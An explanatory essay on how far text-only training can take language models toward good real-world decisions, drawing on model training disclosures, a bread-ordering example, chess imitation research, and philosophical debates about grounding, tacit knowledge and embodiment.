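# How far learning from text alone can go toward competent real-world decisions

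## What text-only learning, lookahead and competent decisions are

Text-only learning means training a computer model to predict written text, without images, sensors or actions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began this way. Researchers disagree about how far this training can help a system make good decisions in real situations, such as how much stock to order, which patient to see first, or whether to wait. Some think a system that has learned from most of human writing and can think ahead before it acts could judge as well as people or better. Others think good judgement requires senses and a body, or the experience of acting and seeing the results.

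No leading model of 2026 learned from text alone, so a successful product does not by itself show how far text-only learning can go. To know what text contributed to a result, we need to know what else went into the system.

### The ladder from text to a robot body

Starting from text alone, the usual additions, in order of their distance from plain text, are lookahead when answering, reinforcement learning in software environments, live search and memory, images and video, and a robot body. Developers do not add them in that order. Images, for example, are often added near the start.

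A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token really came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the bar means "given". This goal doesn't explicitly include facts or decisions, but a model will do better at continuing "He took the tray out of the oven without gloves and" if it has learned what hot metal does to hands. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the more general point that writing is full of events, actions and consequences, and that a story often runs in the order goal, observation, action, next observation. Training on text can therefore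 exercise both a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do, and a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict how a situation will change, including after an action. The model practices the policy when it predicts the action, and the world model when it predicts the observation that follows.

The strong model closest to learning from text alone is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2026) lists text as its only modality, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes each stage of its training. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. Before any further training, it scored 90.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, and 64.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its training was still a little short of purely text-only learning, because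 DeepSeek mixed in "agentic data" partway through, which usually means records of software agents using tools.

Lookahead means predicting and comparing the results of possible actions before choosing one, either by a search procedure or by reasoning in words. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and in that working it can try a step, find that it leads nowhere and try another. Users can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the working off or at full length, which allows a comparison within one model:

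| Test | Working off | Full working |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 7.7 | 37.7 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 57.9 |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software, with tools) | 73.6 | 80.6 |

The gain is very large on problems where the answer can be worked out from the question in many steps. It is modest on factual questions, where the model either learned the fact or didn't, and on software repair, where running the code provides corrections anyway. Working through a contest problem is related to predicting what an action will do in the world, but it is a different task. DeepSeek had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, so the table does not show how much a raw text predictor would gain from thinking longer.

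Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the outcome and adjusts the system to score higher. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, making several attempts at the same task while the training strengthened whatever led to the better-than-average attempts. DeepSeek merged the specialists into one model by having that model write its own answers and moving its probabilities toward the specialists' probabilities. When the task is to fix a program or operate a desktop, the model chooses actions and receives their results, which text-only learning leaves out. Training of this kind is common. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reviews that model's reinforcement-learning environments, some of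 which are for computer use.

Live search and memory change the information available to a model while it works, but not its training. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools, instructions and stored notes. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, where it acts, observes the result and acts again. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 37.7 to 48.2 when it had web search and a tool for running Python code. Search mostly returns more text, but that text can be from this morning or about a particular street.

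Images, audio and video bring in material that nobody has first put into words. Here the developers differ:

| Model | Text (tokens) | Images | Audio and video | Added robot-task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | none | none | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | none | none listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | over 10 trillion | over 1 billion | over 1 million hours of each | none listed |
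| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases in the same line. It notes that part of the audio and video was included as transcripts or captions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video for an earlier Gemini model.

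Even a robotics model may not control a robot's limbs directly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a system built on the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra training on physical reasoning tasks. The system takes in text, images, video and audio and outputs text, which other software can turn into movement. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists robotics models separately from general ones such as Gemini 4 Argon.

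The leading general models of 2026 combine text with lookahead, reinforcement learning, search and memory, and at least still images, but they have no body. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same combination without images, which makes it a useful comparison, though not a clean one.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the training data more precisely than this. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish training summaries, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the official form requires only broad ranges. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of these summaries by the Irish research group AIAL, grades them from A+ to F and gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ each for usefulness. The category "text" is also blurry. Anthropic used synthetic data from speech-to-text and vision-language models, and OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data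 representing real office work. Some of the text a model learns from was therefore produced by another model from audio or images, or written by experts as training exercises.

### What makes a decision competent

A competent decision, in the sense that decision theory gives the phrase, is the choice of the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(s)

Here s is one possible outcome, and Σₛ means adding up over all possible outcomes. U(s) is how good that outcome would be by the standards of whoever the decision serves. P(s | do(a)) is the probability of s if the decision-maker brings a about, as opposed to observing that a has happened. A world model supplies that probability. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the term similarly, as a system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the present state and an action.

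Most real decisions come in sequences, and the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. Zhu describes this general case as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, where the policy can use all past observations and actions.

Applying the formula in practice takes more than arithmetic. Consider a café manager ordering tomorrow's bread (a hypothetical case, although an AI has run a real café). The manager has to check whether tomorrow is a holiday, whether the road is closed and whether today's bread sold out by noon. The next step is to predict what each possible order would lead to and judge how good those results are, counting the regular who leaves without a loaf if that matters to the owner. Sometimes it is best to gather more information first, if it is worth the effort. The order must then reach the bakery in the right units and before the deadline. If the day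 differs from the forecast, the manager should change the next order. Control engineers build this kind of correction into their machines. As Zhu explains, the controller plans several steps, carries out only the first, observes and plans again.

The café buys loaves for 2 each and sells them for 5, and unsold loaves are worthless. Its customers want 20, 40 or 60 loaves a day, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The manager has never worked there and knows only what they have read about the typical café, where the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

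| Loaves ordered | Profit if customers want 20 | If they want 40 | If they want 60 | True average | Average the manager expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 110 |
| 60 | −20 | 80 | 180 | 70 | 120 |

The manager orders 60, expecting to make 120 a day, but makes 70. An order of 40 would have made 90, so the mistake costs 20 a day.

The method was fine, and operations textbooks teach it as the newsvendor problem. Each loaf too few loses 3 in profit and each loaf too many wastes 2, so the manager should order the smallest amount that covers demand on at least 3/(3+2), or 60%, of days. Forty loaves cover demand on 80% of days in the real café but only 50% in the typical café, where the same rule gives 60. Rechecking the arithmetic would only have confirmed that wrong order. The manager got the method from text, and local experience would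 have supplied the numbers.

To see how much experience the manager needs, suppose the first ten days bring three of low demand, five of middling and two of high. That record is about 13 times as probable under the café's true probabilities as under the textbook ones, so a manager weighing those two possibilities would soon switch, having given up about 200 in profit. What the manager can learn depends partly on the size of the order, and it helps that the mistaken order was large. A manager who stocks 60 loaves sees each day's full demand, but one who stocks 40 and sells out can't tell whether customers wanted 40 or 60.

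If a predecessor had left a notebook of daily demand, the manager could have learned the same thing from text on the first morning. The manager was missing facts about this one café, and only because nobody had written them down where the manager could read them. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how many real decisions are like this, and how many depend on things that people never write down or cannot.

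### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that text is enough may mean any of three things, and arguments often shift from one to another. The weakest claim is that text-only learning gives useful judgement, meaning better decisions than someone would otherwise have made. The manager meets this standard by making 70 a day, compared with 60 for a timid colleague who always orders 20. A stronger claim is that text-only learning matches experts. In this example, that means making 90 a day, as someone who knows the café's real pattern of demand would. The strongest claim is that it surpasses experts. Even in this small problem, an expert's result can be improved on, because a forecaster who could tell each day's demand in advance, from the weather or a list of local events, would make 114.

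Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that a system is useful requires comparing it with what people would do without it. Showing that it matches experts requires testing it against real experts who have the same information, time and tools. Showing that it is better requires all of this and enough cases to rule out luck, because a bad decision can turn out better than a good one. For example, the mistaken order of 60 beats the correct order of 40 on one day in five, by 180 to 120. High exam scores like those of DeepSeek's pretrained model are not direct evidence for any of these claims, since exams measure what a model can recall and work out, with no decision at stake.

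The ladder also affects how much successes and failures count as evidence about text-only learning. If a model with pictures, reinforcement learning and live search outperforms experts, any of its ingredients could be responsible, so the result is weak evidence about text alone. If the same model fails at something, that is fairly strong evidence against text-only learning too, at least for that task and the methods of the time, because the model had the text and more. This inference can still be wrong if an addition did harm or a poorly designed harness kept the model from using what it had learned.

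## The case that reading plus lookahead is enough

The café manager who ordered 60 loaves had a sound method and the wrong numbers, and a predecessor's notebook would have fixed that. People who think reading can take a system most of the way to good judgement believe that most decisions are like this one. Somebody has usually written down what the decision-maker needs, or enough of it for a careful reader to work out the rest. Their case has four premises:

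1. Writing records the decisions and outcomes of far more lives than anyone could live.
2. A system can predict that writing well only by modeling the people and events that produced it.
3. Lookahead turns this knowledge into choices that nobody wrote down.
4. With its breadth, its patience and the pooled expertise of everyone it has read, such a system could then judge better than any one person.

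### What good prediction demands

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words if a token is about three quarters of an English word. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than half a million years to read them all. Much of this text is code, repetition and chatter rather than a record of decisions. But court judgments, accident inquiries, medical case reports and product reviews record what many different people chose and what happened as a result, while a human expert sees only one career's worth of decisions.

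The best-known argument that predicting all this requires understanding comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that a model can't predict the next token well without understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of human writing come from people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, so a system has to work out what in the world produces those statistics in order to predict the writing.

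Suppose a thousand café notebooks record the weather and whether the bread sold out. Half the days are wet, and the bread sells out on 80% of dry days and 20% of wet ones. Training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. A model that has learned only the overall rate gives "sold out" a probability of 50% every day, and its penalty averages 1 bit a day. A model that has learned the link between rain and sales averages about 0.72 bits, so training pushes models toward learning that link.

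Still, predicting text well doesn't strictly require a picture of the world, because training rewards any shortcut that scores equally well. Training also rewards only what helps predict the text, so if nobody noted the weather, a model gains nothing by modeling its effect. Studies of models' internals are needed to tell whether real models form something like a picture of the world or only a large stock of shortcuts.

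Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, favor a version of the shortcut view. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a famous problem about three doors and a prize. About a year later, language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had since written about the altered puzzle or developers had patched the answer by hand, not because the models reasoned better. When they invented a new variant, the models' answers again differed starkly from people's. This may well explain the results on individual famous puzzles. It can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, does so much better at contest mathematics when it writes out its working, because the model has read the same text either way.

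The premise about lookahead relies on that kind of improvement. Sutskever made the same point in 2023, when he told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good when allowed to think out loud. The same approach could help a café decide how many loaves to order. Many writers have described what a closed road does to passing trade, and others have described school holidays or heatwaves, but probably nobody has described a café facing all three on a Thursday in June. A system that can predict each effect can still imagine ordering 20, 40 or 60 loaves under those conditions and compare the results. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, and people need to have written about only a few of them, provided that the effects combine in a way the system can predict.

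Sutskever went further, saying that one can ask a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. People of every level of ability write, so a model might learn how choices change as ability rises and continue the trend past the most capable person in the data. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But there is no text from anyone beyond that point to show whether the trend continues.

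In the same interview Sutskever said that developers could "still go very far in text only", though he thought adding images and other media looked fruitful. Asked what might make the technology disappoint, he named reliability. By November 2025 he had a more basic worry, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*). Models by then were trained with reinforcement learning and on images as well as text, so the remark counts against reading plus lookahead too.

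### How a model can beat the players it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that, at least in chess, a model that imitates people can surpass them. They trained small language models on human games from the website Lichess to predict the written record one character at a time, in notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". They limited one model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, another's to 1300 and another's to 1500, which is an ordinary amateur's rating. The models weren't shown the board or told the rules, and they used no reinforcement learning or search, so the result, unusually, isolates what a model can learn from text alone.

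Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain depended on the sampling temperature τ, which controls how closely a model keeps to the most likely continuation by replacing each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). If a model gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, it plays them in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 it plays the most likely move 79% of the time, and at 0.001, the setting at which the models did best, it plays that move practically always.

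Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat its best source, if all the sources contribute equally to every position. Its average reward is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (1/k) × [R(source 1) + … + R(source k)] ≤ the largest R(source)

At a low temperature, the model plays the move most favored by the players it learned from, which amounts to a majority vote. Weak players mostly make reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders. The uneven gains fit this explanation. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

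The arithmetic of voting shows how far this can go. If eleven judges each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. More judges help, but only if they don't go wrong together:

| The judges | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
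|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent errors | 75% | 98% |
| Each right 60% of the time, all wrong together on 30% of questions, otherwise independent | 70% | 70% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always in agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 25% | 2% |

The bottom row describes a subject on which most people are mistaken. Pooling their opinions there makes things worse.

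Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit went up. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. If so, the stronger players share gaps in knowledge that a vote can't fill, which probably explains why one model failed to improve.

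Sources can also differ in what they know about. Suppose ten specialists answer four-option questions spread evenly over their ten subjects. Each knows one subject perfectly and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 32.5% on average. On any question, the right answer gets the specialist's vote and, on average, a quarter of the other nine, or 32.5% of the votes, while each wrong answer gets 22.5%. A model that copies the mixture scores 32.5%, no better than any specialist. A model that always gives the answer with the highest average share scores 100%. But if the nine non-specialists all believe the same myth, the myth gets 90% of the votes and the second model repeats it.

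*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this route "skill selection" and notes that it works when experts mostly produce data within their own expertise. It also describes a third route, the closest of these to what lookahead needs, in which a model combines knowledge from several sources, none of which had all of it. The framework doesn't cover discovering new skills, and Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

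Breadth and pooling can therefore let a model outperform the individuals who supplied its text, which counters the claim that imitators can only copy. The chess results are weaker evidence that imitators can beat the best people, since the models beat weak players but stopped at an ordinary level. Chess is also unusually well suited to learning from text, because the list of moves determines the whole position and every game has a result, whereas a café's paperwork leaves out most of what happens there.

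### Whether talk can stand in for practice

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. He couldn't do their calculations or build their instruments, but by the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them. Collins called this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to do the work (contributory expertise). In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", that someone with enough of this fluency could, in principle, be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture and admit that it may be wrong.

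Collins tested himself with an imitation game, a version of the Turing test in which a person tries to pass as a member of another group. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Of nine other specialists who read the answers, seven couldn't tell who was who and two picked Collins as the physicist. In a related experiment, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. That fits the theory, because blind people spend their lives in conversation with the sighted, while few sighted people talk much with the blind.

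By 2015 Collins had drifted away from the field, and he took a harder test with eight new questions. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports the test in detail. Gravitational-wave physicists marked the anonymous answers out of 32. Other gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, and Collins scored 25. Astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department averaged 19, and social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

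These results help the case for reading, because many important decisions are made in words. Collins points out that managers of large projects, peer reviewers and funding committees judge technical work that they mostly don't do themselves. But the organizers of the first game banned mathematical questions, and Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book on expertise, objects that mathematics is central to the work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 scores are weak evidence against that preference, since the other physicists did much worse than Collins, though explaining a detector in words isn't the same as finding the error in a paper. Collins himself argued at length with the director of a detector project about unexplained noise, and found a respectable technical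 objection. He still wrote afterwards that interactional expertise is almost never a sufficient basis for such judgements.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had raised a deeper objection since the 1960s, arguing that computers couldn't have human-like intelligence without bodies. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, used cases like this to distinguish communities from individuals. A community's language depends on the bodies of its members, so talking lions would have no word for a chair as we know it. But an individual can learn the community's language without that kind of body. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, replied that Collins misunderstood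 what embodiment is. Philosophers also pointed out that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back.

Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007) moved somewhat closer to agreement in *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a four-part exchange. Selinger argued that the body matters when someone first acquires language, and challenged Collins to explain how anything without a body could learn to speak fluently. Collins conceded that his evidence was weaker support for the body's irrelevance than he had thought. But he maintained that Selinger's argument required only a minimal body, "a vestigial thing", and that the useful question was how little body a person can have and still learn from others. Dreyfus thought both had a point, but that Collins still missed how important bodily engagement is for full understanding.

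Language models have since met Selinger's challenge as far as fluency goes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no body, but it learned from people who do and writes fluently, which is roughly what Collins's distinction allows. This doesn't settle Dreyfus's point, because he never equated full understanding with fluency.

Collins doesn't think his own theory favors machines. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test without some way of embedding it in social life, though it might need only a minimal body. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) grants that language models come much closer to human socialization than earlier AI did, and that in some senses "language contains practice". But he holds that learning from the internet isn't socialization. He says someone who only reads the journals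 has "primary source knowledge", which ranks below interactional expertise because it lacks the specialists' unwritten understanding. All his successful impostors had years of live conversation. They also had bodies and many other practices to draw on, so the experiments show only that a person can do without one particular practice, not all of them.

### What the written record leaves out

Collins's favorite example of unwritten understanding is a 1996 paper by Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose claims to have detected the waves had lost credibility. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it. Specialists knew to ignore it, but an outsider could not have learned this from reading the journal. Collins and Thorne report a similar case, in which physicists dismissed a well-presented fringe paper partly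 because they had never heard of the author or the journal.

A defender of reading can reply that such judgements leave traces in print, such as an author's thin record or a journal whose contributors mostly cite each other. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might stumble on similar criteria from these traces, but they doubt that physicists would trust a statistical substitute, which could also screen out every new idea. A lack of citations is a poor signal too, since by their account most published papers attract few or none. But some of what Collins missed was in print. In the 2015 test he gave an outdated reason for building detectors underground, because physicists in the field had changed their minds while he was away. He traced the change by comparing papers from 2000 and 2011, and a system that had read both could have done the same.

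Practical know-how can be harder to recover from text. Collins and Thorne describe the early days of a type of gas laser, when scientists who built it from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the capacitor, upside down above the laser, which kept the wire short. They could do this without knowing why it mattered. The explanation later appeared in print, and defenders of reading can say that most decisions aren't made at the frontier of laser building. That reply is weaker for local facts, because every café has some that nobody has written down and usually nobody will.

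People also leave out what every reader knows. A recipe writer tells the cook to drain the pasta but doesn't mention that the pot is heavy. The reply to this objection is stronger, because people do write down obvious facts when something goes wrong, as in accident reports and safety leaflets. Text can also teach facts it doesn't state, since inferring that the pot is heavy helps a model predict a story about someone dropping it.

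The bias toward success is more troublesome. Suppose 100 cafés try a bold expansion and 20 succeed. Half of the owners who succeed write about it, but only one in twenty of those who fail do. The record then holds 10 successes and 4 failures, so the expansion seems to work 71% of the time instead of 20%. Reading more accounts of the same kind only makes a reader more confident in the 71%. A reader who knew how often each group writes could correct for this by dividing the 10 successes by 0.5 to get 20, and the 4 failures by 0.05 to get 80. But those rates have to come from a source other than the accounts, such as a register that lists every café whether or not its owner wrote about the expansion.

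Writing also repeats mistakes, but it often contains the corrections too. In 2025, Collins and Thorne asked a panel of language models whether vaccines cause autism, and the models consistently rejected this popular false claim. They note that this could reflect the consensus in the literature or adjustments that developers made after the initial training. Either way, it's an easy case, because researchers had studied the question extensively and published their findings. If everyone in a trade follows the same bad rule of thumb and nobody has checked it, a model has no written correction to learn from.

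The weakest premise is therefore that writing records people's decisions and outcomes. It records many of them, but the sample is skewed and often lacks the local details or the results. *More problems of large language models* (2026) similarly sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. The other premises can't make up for a bad record. Better prediction reproduces the record's biases more exactly, a majority vote keeps any errors its authors share, and lookahead still leads the café manager to order 60 loaves, however careful the reasoning. The case for reading is strongest where people keep complete records that include outcomes, as in chess, and where the decision-maker has access to the notebook.

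## The case that judgement needs senses or a body

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that even a complete written record would not be enough to teach good judgement. Their arguments are that words learned only from other words may mean nothing to the system that uses them, that people may have skills nobody can put into words, and that text may carry too little information about the physical world. Writers often treat these arguments as one, although they lead to different conclusions. For example, knowing what the word "bread" means may be neither necessary nor sufficient for ordering the right number of loaves.

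### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself and not only to the people who read them. For example, someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find characters explained only by more characters. Harnad compared this to a "merry-go-round", as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a person who knows no Chinese could, with good enough instructions, return the right character for every character handed in and convince outsiders that they knew the language.

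Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the world outside the system. Otherwise, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, the symbols mean something only to the people who interpret them, like the words in a book. In his solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes, the system takes in a copy of what reaches its senses, reduces it to the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, and attaches names to those kinds. It can then build other meanings by combining names. In Harnad's example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls learning through the senses direct grounding and learning through words indirect grounding. He therefore accepts that a learner can learn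 a great deal from words, provided that some of those words first get their meaning outside language.

His conclusion is about meaning, and it affects only some decisions. A system that doesn't know what rain is can still read the café notebooks that link rain to poor bread sales, receive the message "wet tomorrow" and recommend a smaller order. It would do equally well if the notebooks and the manager's messages used "blue" for wet and "green" for dry, because the people who write the notebooks and the manager connect the words to the weather and the loaves. But if the manager gives the system a camera and asks it to check the sky, the system itself has to connect "wet" to what rain looks like.

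### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Their thought experiment runs as follows:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable.
2. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A.
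3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, partly because A reads sense into the replies.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, so it can't build the catapult or work out what would happen. It might get away with "Cool idea!"
5. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

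Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions, and they argue that no quantity of these would let it learn what speakers intend. They also asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the thought experiment's question about how to fend off a bear with sticks, and its answers were no help.

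The octopus has two handicaps when A asks for help with the bear. It has had no contact with bears, and it has read almost nothing about them, so its failure doesn't show that lack of contact alone prevents good decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only the first handicap, since its training text very probably includes advice from people who have met bears. If it gave A good advice, Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood the advice, but their thought experiment would give A no reason to distrust it. The catapult is a harder case, because nobody has written about that particular device and a useful reply has to predict how untested rope and wood will behave. Finding out whether a model can do that requires testing it.

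Philosophers have also challenged the conclusion about meaning. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), apply this idea to language models, whose words also come from a community that uses them to talk about things. This is a good reply about reference, but having words that refer doesn't improve anyone's choices, and Putnam might still have cut down a beech if he had been sent alone to fell a diseased elm.

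In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière note that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. They ask whether it also arises for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They argue that a model's internal state can refer to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if training selected it for doing so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers, can select for such states because the scorers care whether the answers are true. Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this kind of grounding. However, human scoring goes beyond text-only learning, so it is less certain that their argument covers a model trained only to predict text.

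### Five levels of experience

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues made the objection more practical in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They rank the sources a learner might have in five levels: a small collection of text, the text of the internet, perception, a body with which to act, and social life. Their example is the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They suggest that a learner with a small collection of text knows little more than that people can hold all three. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. Pictures and video show texture and relative size, but a learner has to handle the objects to learn how much force each will take.

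This argument is about knowledge, so it does concern decisions. Someone packing a lunchbox, for example, should know which items will bruise. But people write about bruised fruit, and researchers have to measure how much of each level a reader can get from text. The levels also needn't come in order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from acting in software without ever seeing an image. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) points out that Bisk and colleagues accept a virtual body, so even this ranking doesn't require a robot.

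### Skills that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A rider who leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v stays balanced by following a curve of radius

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At half that speed it is under 4 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it teaches nobody to ride.

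Still, people can pass on knowledge in writing without being able to state it. English speakers write "a big old red barn" and almost never "a red old big barn". Few could explain the rule, but a language model learns it from examples. Text can convey tacit knowledge that affects what people write, but mostly not knowledge that affects only how they move their hands. Cycling is also a physical skill rather than a decision. A manager deciding whether to send a courier out by bicycle on an icy morning needs to know that bicycles slip on ice, which is in print. Polanyi's point is more serious for decisions that depend on a perception nobody describes, such as a nurse's sense that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests.

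Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with Collins about embodiment, developed an account of skill with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed because the instructor said so. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan and worries about whether it will work. A proficient driver feels that the car is entering a bend too fast but must still think about what to do, whereas an expert eases off without deliberating. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a machine that follows rules can't get beyond the early stages. As evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers while playing at five seconds a move, which left him little room for analysis. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

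The Dreyfus brothers' account concerns the quality of decisions, and it was a strong objection to the rule-based software of the time. It is weaker against neural networks, such as the chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had no explicit rules to follow. Text can produce something like the expert's quick recognition, at least in chess. The brothers also thought that learners must care about how their own choices turn out, but the chess models played like ordinary amateurs without doing so. That claim is more about acting and living with the results than about having a body.

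The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), arguing that robots could do without an internal description of the world. His robots had layers of control, each connecting sensors to movement fairly directly. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places it could see. No central program kept a map, because the robot could always look again. One robot, Herbert, wandered around offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans.

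Looking again works well when the robot can sense everything that matters. But the café manager can't observe tomorrow's demand for bread and has to predict it. Brooks's argument therefore applies to many physical decisions made from moment to moment, but to few of the decisions that managers, doctors and investors discuss in advance. People who emphasize the senses also disagree about whether machines need a world model. Brooks wanted to do without one, whereas Yann LeCun wants machines to learn a better one.

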